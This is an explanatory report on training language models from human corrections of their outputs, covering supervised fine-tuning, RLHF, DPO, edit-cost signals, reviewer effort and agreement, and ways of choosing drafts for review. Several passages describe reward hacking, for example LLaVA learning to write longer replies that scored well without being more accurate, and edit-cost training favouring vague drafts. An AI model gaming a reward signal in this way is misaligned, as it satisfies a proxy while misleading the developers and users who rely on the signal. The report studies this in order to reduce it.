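# Training language models on human corrections of their outputs

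## What training on human corrections means

In training on human corrections, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and writing assistants, answers a prompt. A person then rewrites the answer or marks its faults, and developers use these corrections to train the model to make fewer mistakes. This is one form of training on human feedback. In the standard form, people choose between answers without changing them. Correcting an answer takes more effort than choosing one, but users of writing assistants, coding tools and software for clinical notes already correct drafts every day because they need a text they can use.

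### What the model learns and what a correction changes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it computes how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce an answer it selects a token, appends it and computes again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

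Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_j$ its $j$-th token and $y_{<j}$ the tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, and $\theta$ is its parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, developers adjust these numbers until the model gives high probability to the next token in a very large body of existing documents. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, cite Llama 3, which its developers pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens from the internet.

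That objective does not distinguish true text from false text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have information about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Alignment here means that the model does what its users and developers intend and avoids what they would object to, including false statements.

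Suppose someone asks a model where the Danube begins and ends, and it produces this 20-word answer:

> The Danube rises in the Black Forest in Austria, flows east through ten countries, and empties into the Caspian Sea.

A reviewer (anyone who judges or changes an answer, whether a hired annotator, an expert or a user) replaces "Austria" with "Germany" and "Caspian" with "Black", and leaves the other 18 words unchanged. This gives three texts: the prompt $x$, the draft $y$ (the answer before anyone changed it) and the correction $y'$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triple and records an empty edit, $y' = y$, when the user changes nothing. It also computes an edit cost, which measures how much the reviewer changed. Counted in words, the edit cost in this example is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1. The paper uses Levenshtein distance,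 the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

Correcting an answer does not change the model's parameters, so the model may well tell the next person who asks that the Danube flows into the Caspian Sea. Later behaviour changes when developers add the prompt, the original answer and the correction to a training set and run an optimizer, which calculates and applies small changes to the parameters that make the correction more probable. Because the same parameters produce the answers to every other prompt, the change can carry over to differently worded questions, but it can also disturb answers that nobody wanted to change. Some corrections are also unsound training targets. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 45% of edited outputs in one clinical product contained added information that the model's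 inputs did not support.

### Earlier work

The idea comes from machine translation. Edmundson and Hays (1958), in *Research Methodology for Machine Translation*, described a cycle at the RAND Corporation in which a computer turned Russian physics and mathematics articles into rough English, a post-editor marked up the printout, and researchers used the marks to improve the glossary and the program before the next cycle. If post-editors kept preferring one English equivalent for a Russian word, it moved up the glossary entry. O’Brien, in *Post-editing*, dates the practical use of post-editing, the revision of machine translations by hand, to the 1980s, when the systems became good enough to be worth revising. Later the system itself learned from the edits. Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie (2014), in *Learning from Post-Editing*, updated statistical translation systems as edited sentences came back,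 and *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (2019) describes the same procedure for neural networks, with an update after each sentence. Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017), in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, tested this with 29 translation students working on patents. Updating reduced the students' edits from about 35 per hundred words to about 30, but it saved no significant amount of time, and they gained more speed from practice over the five days. The theory came from outside translation. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied a system whose user returns something slightly better than what the system offered, but not necessarily the best answer. They proved that the system can learn from this feedback. If each improvement closes at least a fixed fraction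 of the gap to the best answer, and if the user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of measurable features, then the system's average shortfall after $T$ attempts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

### Four kinds of feedback

Ratings and comparisons take the least effort to collect. A reviewer gives the Danube draft two stars out of five, or sees it beside a second answer, "The Danube runs from Germany to the Black Sea", and picks the second. A comparison is a judgement that one of two answers is better, with neither of them changed. It doesn't record the reason for the choice. The reviewer may have cared about the geography or just liked the shorter sentence, and training can separate these reasons only over many comparisons. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback formats, shows that ratings lose information too, using a Portuguese sentence about the best food in the world that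 a system translated as a sentence about the worst. A score of 0.7 doesn't show that the meaning was reversed, but an annotator can show it by marking "worst" as a major accuracy error.

A correction also implies that one text is better than another, at least if the reviewer knew what they were doing. It shows where the fault lies (two words out of 20) and what a better answer looks like. It gives weak evidence that the other 18 words are acceptable, though a hurried reviewer may have missed something. Writing a correction takes more effort and knowledge than choosing between answers. Someone who doesn't know where the Danube ends might still prefer the more plausible of two answers, but could not correct either. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), similarly rates corrective feedback as highly informative but more work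 for the user.

Comments are somewhere in between. "Wrong country, and wrong sea" points out both errors but doesn't correct them, so a person or a model still has to write the better answer. However, a comment can give a reason or a general rule, such as "give the country where the source lies today", which an edit that swaps two words cannot.

The last kind is a signal the developer infers from a user's behaviour, such as copying the answer or asking the question again, without anyone explicitly judging the output. Such signals take users no extra effort to produce and are easy to misread, but they can be better than one might expect. Shivaswamy and Joachims took the search logs of 16 students and moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. The new ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%, according to the relevance judgements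 of five human assessors. Most of the rest were ties in which the clicks had not changed the order.

Researchers disagree about whether a user's edits are implicit feedback or corrections. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, count them as implicit because people edit for their own purposes, not to teach the model. Zou and colleagues count them as corrective. In this report, a changed answer is a correction whatever the user's motive, because the developer has the better text and doesn't have to guess it.

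### From feedback to training

The simplest way to use a correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to give a chosen answer, here $y'$, higher probability. SFT uses the same next-token objective as pre-training, but on a small set of approved answers. It has two weaknesses for corrections. First, it doesn't use the draft, so training pushes up the probability of all 20 words of the Danube answer alike, including the 18 that the model had already produced. Second, it treats the correction as a good answer, when the reviewer may only have made a bad draft passable. Misra and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on $y'$ can then lead to poor behaviour, even though $y'$ is still better than $y$.

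Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on claims of that form. Its data are preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with one labelled better. Developers usually begin with a model that has been through SFT. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r(x, y)$ that predicts how people would rate it. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a person preferring $y'$ to $y$ depends only on the difference between their scores. In the last phase, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty grows as the language model moves away from the reference model, a fixed copy of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the answers within the range where the reward model is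 accurate and stops the language model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The full procedure is costly, since it involves several models and constant sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the preference pairs directly and needs no separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution: the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the model:

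$$r(x, y) = \beta \left[ \log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, with each difference of logarithms written as the logarithm of a ratio. With a correction as the better answer and the draft as the worse one, the DPO loss is

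$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y, y') \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma \left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)$ is the loss, the number that training makes as small as possible by changing the parameters $\theta$.
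- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$, $y$ and $y'$ are the prompt, the draft and the correction.
- $\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the correction, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same text. The terms with $y$ are the same quantities for the draft.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
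- $\beta$ is a positive constant that developers choose. The smaller it is, the further the model may move from the reference model.

At the start the two models are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Danube correction and halves that of the draft, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls only to about 0.63. If it multiplies the first probability by 100 and divides the second by 100, the loss falls to about 0.34. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round affect the parameter updates most. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because a simpler version without it could make the model's text degenerate.

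The Danube draft and its correction share their first eight words, so the contributions of those words to this formula cancel exactly. The two texts first differ at "Austria" and "Germany". Later shared words do not quite cancel, because the text before them differs. Some methods, including RLHF-V, give the changed words extra weight.

Correction pairs also differ from ordinary ones because a person supplies one of the answers, possibly one the model would almost never have produced. In standard RLHF, the model generates both answers and reviewers can only pick the better one. Misra and colleagues stress that this difference changes both the theory and the practical results. Tucker and colleagues think it mostly helps. They trained models of 124 million to 13 billion parameters on three standard RLHF benchmarks (positive film reviews, summaries and assistant dialogue). On all three, the models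 learned faster from improved drafts than from comparisons, even when the improvements were small or noisy.

A third use of the same triple ignores the wording of the correction and keeps only the edit cost. Developers can train a model to predict the edit cost of a draft, then use reinforcement learning to reduce that cost. This carries an obvious risk of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. The signal is nearly always a proxy. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the example of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that reward models score highly and people do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes long explanations that win reward because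 the reward model associates length with quality. Training on edit cost would probably have the opposite effect and favor drafts that say too little. For example, "The Danube rises in Europe and flows into a sea" is useless, but its edit cost could well be zero because it contains nothing to correct. An error that reviewers tend to overlook also adds nothing to the edit cost.

### The loop in five steps

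Put together, the work forms a loop, and one pass through it is a round.

1. **Answer.** The model receives a prompt $x$ and generates a draft $y$.
2. **Review.** A person reads the draft and corrects it, comments on it or lets it stand.
3. **Convert.** Developers turn the result into training data. The Danube triple can become an SFT example ($x$ with $y'$), a preference pair ($y'$ over $y$) or a cost of 0.1.
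4. **Retrain.** The optimizer adjusts the parameters on the new data.
5. **Test.** Developers put fresh prompts to the retrained model, and check whether the errors have become rarer and whether anything else has got worse.

Rounds vary widely in size. Karimova and colleagues retrained after every sentence, and their protocol has no separate test between updates. Tucker and colleagues typically gathered 64 pairs for each update. The fifth step is still needed after such small updates, because low loss on the corrections shows only that the model has fitted them. A question about the Volga is a better check, because that river does empty into the Caspian Sea and a model that has only learned to avoid the word "Caspian" will get it wrong.

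## Deciding which outputs people review and what they do with them

A popular assistant produces more outputs in a day than a team of reviewers could read in a year. Developers therefore have to decide which outputs people review, and whether reviewers compare an output with another, mark its faults, comment on it or rewrite it. Because reviewers' time is limited, longer reviews mean that fewer outputs get reviewed, which makes it more important to choose them well.

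### Comparing two answers

A reviewer who compares two answers has to read both and, if they state facts, check both, so comparing takes more work than it may seem. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared two long answers about a source document, such as a news article or a scientific paper. Each comparison took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 9% to the time, so the annotators probably spent most of it reading.

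The annotators often disagreed about which answer was better. On 100 items that all of them judged, Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected from random choices and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, two annotators with this kappa pick the same one slightly less than three-quarters of the time.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher kappa, 0.89, for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of 40,476 comparisons that the chip maker Nvidia collected. This version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The developers then kept the three judgements closest to each other and dropped the pairs on which even those three were far apart. This probably gives cleaner training data, but it means the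 0.89 measures agreement only among the judgements that were kept, not among reviewers in general. The reviewers were also more carefully chosen, and those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. Each usable label takes at least three people's time, and the discarded pairs include some on which people simply want different things.

A choice between two answers yields at most one bit of information. Developers can make that bit more useful by asking a narrower question than "which is better?". Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, did this for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and often hallucinates, describing things the image does not show. They collected 10,000 human judgements for about $3,000, or 30 cents each. Crowdworkers saw an image, a conversation about it and two possible replies from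 the model. The first question was "Which response has fewer hallucinations in terms of the given image?" A second question, about which reply was more helpful or less incorrect, applied only if the two tied on the first.

Sun and colleagues' template asks people to choose between two replies, not rewrite them, although a footnote says workers could "choose/create" a more helpful one. If both replies mention a dog that isn't there, the worker can only pick the less bad one, and the data contain no reply without the dog. RLHF-V, which had people correct the faulty passages instead, later compared its model with Sun and colleagues' model.

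Sun and colleagues then trained a reward model on the judgements and ran into reward hacking. The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned image model, so it shared that model's weakness at matching words to pictures and sometimes missed hallucinations. Under reinforcement learning, LLaVA learned to write longer replies, which scored well whether or not they were more accurate. The usual remedy is to collect fresh human judgements as the model changes, which is expensive. Sun and colleagues instead used existing text from COCO, a public collection of images with five human captions each. They kept the same 10,000 judgements and added the captions to the reward model's input, next to the image, question and reply, during both training and scoring. If a reply mentions a dog and none of the five captions does, the reward model can use that mismatch to give a low score even when it misreads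 the picture. The method, which they called Factually Augmented RLHF, also penalises length and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

They tested it on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, with GPT-4 rating the replies. The model scored 1.8 before reinforcement learning, 1.8 after ordinary RLHF and 2.1 after the augmented version. On LLaVA-Bench, which tests general quality, the three scores were 86.3, 93.4 and 94.1. Ordinary RLHF made the replies more appealing without making them more truthful, while the augmented version improved both. How much the captions contributed is unclear, because the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the two penalties. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive replies can do well on MMHal-Bench, and a length penalty pushes the model towards short replies. Still, the idea should also work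 for text wherever a trusted reference exists. For example, a reward model with an encyclopedia entry on the Danube in its input could check a claim about where the river ends against the entry, rather than relying on what it learned in training.

### Marking, commenting and rewriting

A reviewer marking the Danube draft only highlights "Austria" and "Caspian". This takes little extra effort once they have read the text, but two reviewers rarely mark the same thing. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on exact passages. They don't regard this as real disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault, and one who skipped a passage might still have agreed with someone else's complaint about it. Reviewers probably agree more often on factual errors, such as the wrong sea, than on dull sentences.

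Comments take more writing. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Nvidia project with more than 7,000 participants from over 80 countries. Three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words about an answer, starting with a fixed phrase that rated how helpful it was. A separate group then edited the answers using the comments. This process would be absurd for the Danube draft, since the comment would be several times longer than the answer. Comments make more sense for a program that runs but handles a rare case badly, because the person who spots the problem may not have an hour to fix it.

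Splitting the work this way also exposed a problem with incentives. Early in the project, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers examined these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. This is probably because an editor who admits a serious fault has to fix it, while a commenter only has to point it out. The bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while the edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33, perhaps because deleting a weak paragraph is easier than writing a good one. The same temptation exists wherever one person both finds and fixes the faults. Separating the two jobs reduces it, but two people then have to read the same draft.

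The most detailed evidence on rewriting comes from fiction. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing, including novelists, poets, teachers and magazine editors. They edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, which were leading models in 2024. The paragraphs averaged 205 words. More than three quarters were literary fiction, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice. A batch of 25 took about three hours and paid $100, or roughly seven minutes and $4 a paragraph. The price is 13 times that of one of Sun and colleagues' judgements, for more skilled people on a different task. The time is about the same as for one of CH-Wang and colleagues' comparisons, so the length of a text and the amount to check can matter more than whether the reviewer compares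 or rewrites.

The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. They replaced text in 74% of them, deleted in 18% and inserted in 8%. For each edit, they chose one of seven reasons that the researchers had drawn up after a pilot study with eight writers. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. One writer, for example, replaced a simile in which loneliness settles over a woman like a heavy blanket with a statement that her mother would never come back. The mix of faults was much the same for all three models.

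Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, averaging 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. The overlap between the passages they changed was 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap, and fell to 0.23 when their reasons also had to match. For example, all three objected to a phrase that compared some numbers to an unsolvable riddle, two because it was a cliché and the third because it was redundant, and both objections seem reasonable.

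The writers agreed more when they judged the results. Twelve of them ranked three versions of a paragraph: the original, one edited by a writer and one edited by a model. No one ranked paragraphs they had seen before. The writer's version came first 65% of the time, and the original came last 60% of the time. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement on the order to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.505. So in a preference pair, labeling the correction as better than the draft can be fairly safe even when another reviewer would have changed different words. However, the judges belonged to the same group as the editors, and readers who like ornate prose might have ranked the versions differently.

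The model-edited versions had an average rank of 1.99, between the writers' versions at about 1.5 and the originals at about 2.5. It made no difference whether the model found the faulty passages itself or worked from passages that a writer had picked out. For this kind of text, then, rewriting was harder than finding the faults and is a better use of human time. The Danube draft is probably the opposite case, because a reviewer needs knowledge to notice that "Caspian" is wrong but can then fix it in a few seconds.

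| Form | Effort | Agreement between reviewers | What developers learn | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | CH-Wang and colleagues: 7 minutes per pair of long answers. Sun and colleagues: 30 cents per pair | Kappa 0.47, or 0.89 after filtering | Which of two answers is better | People can recognise a better answer but couldn't write one |
| Mark | 9% on top of a comparison | Negligible on exact passages | Where the faults are | Long answers with a few local faults |
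| Comment | 50 to 250 words per answer in *HelpSteer3* | No figure for what the comments say | Why something is a fault, sometimes as a general rule | The reviewer can explain a fault but has no time to repair it |
| Rewrite | Chakrabarty and colleagues: 7 minutes and $4 per 205-word paragraph | Overlap of 0.57, or 0.23 if reasons must match | What a better answer looks like | Someone needs the finished text anyway, or the right answer is known |

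### Whether richer feedback is worth the effort

These figures come from different tasks and people, so they can't show which form of feedback is most useful for the same effort. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms on one task. The study recruited 149 people for extra course credit and kept the 136 whose work met a minimum standard. Each participant had 30 minutes to review up to 100 short video clips, each with a one-sentence description. Half the descriptions were correct, a quarter had one error, 15% had two and 10% were completely wrong.

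One group only marked the description right or wrong. A second group selected the words that were wrong, and a third replaced them. In one clip a person carries paper towels upstairs but the description has "bags of books", so the third group could change just those words. The fourth group could type anything, including a whole new sentence, which makes this "free text" closer to a rewrite than to a comment. No group compared two descriptions.

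Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting words. Correcting and free text were slowest, with no significant difference between them. Shahriari and colleagues scored quality by breaking each description into parts, such as the person, the action and the object, and counting how many the participant handled correctly. Free text scored highest over the whole session. In the last quarter, quality fell most for free text, which ended up below both selecting and correcting, and the people typing it also sped up. The University of Florida's *Keeping humans in the loop*, a news article about the study, attributes the decline to boredom or fatigue. That is plausible, but the researchers measured only time and quality, and students hurrying to finish would have produced the same results. Quality fell less for correcting, perhaps because it makes people look at each word.

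The researchers then used the feedback to train two models to judge whether a description fits its clip:

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Richer feedback mostly gave more accurate models, except when people marked which words were wrong. This took them longer than giving a plain yes or no, but the results were no better for one model and worse for the other. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that participants disagreed about which words were wrong, and that this added noise.

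They also tested whether a language model could turn simple feedback into more detailed feedback. Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68% to 82% when Llama 3 rewrote people's word-level corrections as full sentences, but fell from 65% to 26% when Llama 3 did the same with yes-or-no answers. A "no" doesn't identify the error, so Llama 3 had to guess and often invented a plausible one.

The ranking of the forms is weaker evidence than the table suggests. There were only 80 clips for training and 10 for testing. More seriously, the models' prompt included the participant's feedback on the clip, so a model could do well by reading that the participant had answered "no". The accuracies therefore measure how well the models used a reviewer's help on a particular clip, not whether they would make fewer mistakes on new clips without a reviewer, which is the purpose of training on corrections. The quality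 score also favours the richer forms, since a yes-or-no answer scores 0 or 1, while a participant who added correct details could score above 1. The decline over half an hour is probably the more useful finding. It suggests keeping sessions short for demanding forms of review, and checking whether work gets worse during a session.

### Choosing which drafts people see

The simplest selection rule is to skip drafts that a correction can't help. *HelpSteer3* excluded an answer from editing if most commenters had rated it perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to fix, or not helpful at all, since it needed a new answer. This saves the editors' time, but people have to read every answer first. An overall quality rating is also a rough guide to how much work a draft needs. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the correlation between a writer's initial rating of a paragraph and the amount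 of editing was only −0.31, and even paragraphs with the top rating received 2.4 edits on average.

To avoid reading everything, developers can let a model do the first pass. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, worked out a method for preference pairs, and the name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It relies on the fact that a reward model can't fit contradictory labels equally well. If most labels follow a pattern, the reward model learns the pattern and ends up disagreeing with some of its own training data. Those disagreements are a good place to look for mistakes. The method goes as follows:

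1. A general-purpose language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads each pair of answers and labels one as better.
2. The developers train a reward model on these labels.
3. The reward model scores both answers in every pair, and the developers compute the gap

$$\Delta_i = r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt of the $i$-th pair, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that GPT-4o labelled better, $y_i^{-}$ is the other answer and $r$ is the score. A large positive gap means that the reward model agrees with the label. A gap near zero or below it means that the label is suspect.

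4. The developers sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and look for two bends in the resulting curve. Before the first bend, the labels are mostly right. After the second, many are wrong. At the far end, where the gap is more negative than it was positive at the first bend, the developers simply reverse the label without asking anyone.
5. People judge a batch of pairs, starting from the point where the automatic reversals stop.
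6. The developers train a new reward model on the human labels together with the GPT-4o labels that look reliable. They repeat each human label four times so that the large number of machine labels doesn't drown it out, and they leave out machine labels close to the doubtful region. Then they return to step 3.
7. After several passes, the last reward model labels the whole data set.

Xu and colleagues ran the loop on a random quarter of the data. Each batch in step 5 was 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole, so six passes used human labels for 6% of all pairs. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 161,000 training conversations, that is about 9,700 labels. The reward model's accuracy on test data rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6%. On a set of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. Per human label, the targeted method gained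 15.9 times as much accuracy as choosing pairs at random on the conversations, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

The selection was not enough by itself. In a separate test on the conversations, which started from the labels of the smaller GPT-4o mini, five passes raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repetition and the safety margin of step 6, accuracy reached only 75.8%. Without any human labels it reached 75.7%, so the reward model barely improved when it could only correct itself.

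Xu and colleagues then used the finished labels to train language models with DPO, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a model trained only with SFT. On the conversations, the model trained on RLTHF labels won 58.1% of the time, against 55.7% for a model trained on human labels for every pair. On the summaries, they won 62.3% and 60.2% of the time. On this evidence, RLTHF matched or slightly outperformed full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the effort.

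Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for the RLTHF experiments. They took the labels from the two public data sets, trained a reward model on them and reversed every label that it disagreed with, which was 25% of the conversations and 20% of the summaries. They then used the altered set as the correct human labels throughout. This was reasonable in that both data sets contain many labelling errors, and on the conversations a model trained on the altered labels won more often than one trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0%). But RLTHF therefore had to recover labels that one reward model had already made consistent, which should be unusually easy for another reward model to learn. With live reviewers who agree only about three times in four, human labels on 6 to 7% of the data may well be too few.

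In RLTHF, people also correct labels rather than answers. Suppose GPT-4o compares the Danube draft with "The Danube runs from Germany to the Black Sea" and labels the draft as better because it is fuller. If the reward model scores the second answer higher, the pair goes to a reviewer, who reverses the label but does not correct "Austria" and "Caspian" in the draft. If both answers were wrong, neither label would supply the right one.

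To select drafts for correction, developers need a score for each draft rather than a comparison between two. They could train a model on past corrections to predict how much a reviewer would edit a draft. But the model would predict few edits for drafts with the kinds of errors that past reviewers overlooked, so people would see even fewer of those drafts.

### A budget for 1,000 hours

A worked example shows what selection can gain. A developer has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time and more drafts than people can read. The assumptions are:

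- The drafts are about 200 words long, and one person reviews each.
- Reading and checking a draft takes 3 minutes, and correcting a faulty one takes another 5. The total of 8 minutes is close to the 7 that Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers needed.
- One draft in ten needs correcting, and reviewers notice every fault in the drafts they read.
- A model scores all the drafts at no cost in reviewers' time. The tenth that it ranks as most suspect contains half of all the faulty drafts, so half of the drafts in that tenth are faulty.

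If a share $q$ of the drafts that people read is faulty, then

$$\text{corrections per hour} = \frac{60\,q}{3 + 5q}$$

When people review everything, $q$ is 0.1 and they make 1.7 corrections an hour. When they review only the selected tenth, $q$ is 0.5 and they make 5.5 corrections an hour.

| Plan | Drafts available | Drafts reviewed | Hours | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 17,100 | 17,100 | 1,000 | 1,710 |
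| Review a selected tenth of the same drafts | 17,100 | 1,710 | 157 | 860 |
| Review a selected tenth of a larger set for 900 hours, and random drafts from the rest for 100 | 98,200 | 11,600 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The second plan finds half the errors in about a sixth of the time. The third uses the whole budget and yields nearly three times as many corrections as reviewing everything. It also leaves about 4,800 faulty drafts uncorrected, which doesn't matter much if the corrections are only for training, but matters a great deal if the drafts are clinical notes that someone will use.

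The gain depends mostly on how rare errors are. If half of all drafts were faulty, reviewing everything would already give 5.5 corrections an hour, and a perfect selector could raise that only to 7.5. A selector that does no better than chance gives the same 1.7 as reviewing everything. Having three people review each draft would cut all these rates to a third. The formula also gives every correction the same value, although a wrong dose in a clinical note is worse than naming the wrong sea. A developer who knows which errors do the most harm would rank drafts by likely harm instead of by the chance of any error.

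The 100 hours spent on random drafts are needed to estimate how often the model errs in general and what the selector misses, though they produce only about 100 of the 5,000 corrections. The selected drafts can't be used for this because they are unusually bad by design. Under these assumptions, about 5.6% of the unselected drafts are faulty, and a random sample of 1,800 is enough to measure that rate to within about one percentage point. If 10% of the sample were faulty instead, the selector would be doing no better than chance.

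## Training on the corrected answer as a whole

Each correction gives the developer three training signals: an example to imitate, a preference pair and an edit cost. Misra and colleagues point out that researchers usually study these separately. All three apply to the whole answer and don't single out the words the reviewer changed.

### One correction, three signals

To imitate the corrections, developers use SFT. With $n$ corrections, training minimises

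$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose each word is one token and, before training on the Danube correction, the model gives each of the 18 unchanged words a probability of 0.9, but "Germany" and "Black" only 0.05 each. The two changed words then account for 6.0 of the total loss of 7.9. But training raises the model's score for each word in proportion to 1 minus its probability. These increases add up to 1.9 for the two changed words and 1.8 for the other 18, so nearly half of the total increase goes to words that the model already had right.

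Those 18 words are also in the draft, so SFT on the correction can make the draft more probable. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect with real post-edits. After SFT on corrected translations, the uncorrected versions also became more probable, although the model had never trained on them. In the English–Russian data, the uncorrected versions gained more than the corrections.

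Preference training uses the draft as well. The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is

$$m = \beta \times (\text{log-ratio of the correction} - \text{log-ratio of the draft})$$

An answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the Danube correction and −1 for the draft. The correction is then 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the draft 0.37 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) = 0.554$, down from 0.693 at the start. For a loss of 0.1, the ratio of the correction's probability to the draft's would have to be about six billion times what it is under the reference model. As Berger and colleagues note, when two texts share a long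 opening, the remaining words must produce the whole difference.

If the reviewer changed nothing, the correction and the draft are identical, so the margin is always zero and the model learns nothing from the pair with DPO. It can still learn from an approved draft with SFT. This difference matters when many drafts are approved, as in Berger and colleagues' training data, where 57% of the Russian translations had no edits.

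The third signal is the edit cost $c$, which is 0.1 for the Danube draft. Developers train a cost model $f$ to predict the cost from the prompt and the draft:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\big)^2$$

They then use reinforcement learning to find a model whose answers have a low predicted cost, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model:

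$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \big( \bar{c}_{\pi} + \beta\, d_{\pi} \big)$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\pi}$ is the average cost that $\hat{f}$ predicts for the answers that model $\pi$ generates, and $d_{\pi}$ is the average log-ratio of those answers.

The reviewer's new words enter this calculation only through the number 0.1. The cost model receives no indication that "Austria" was the problem, and has to learn this from many other drafts and their costs. The cost also doesn't depend on how serious a change is, so a reviewer who replaced "rises" with "begins" and "empties" with "flows" would produce the same 0.1.

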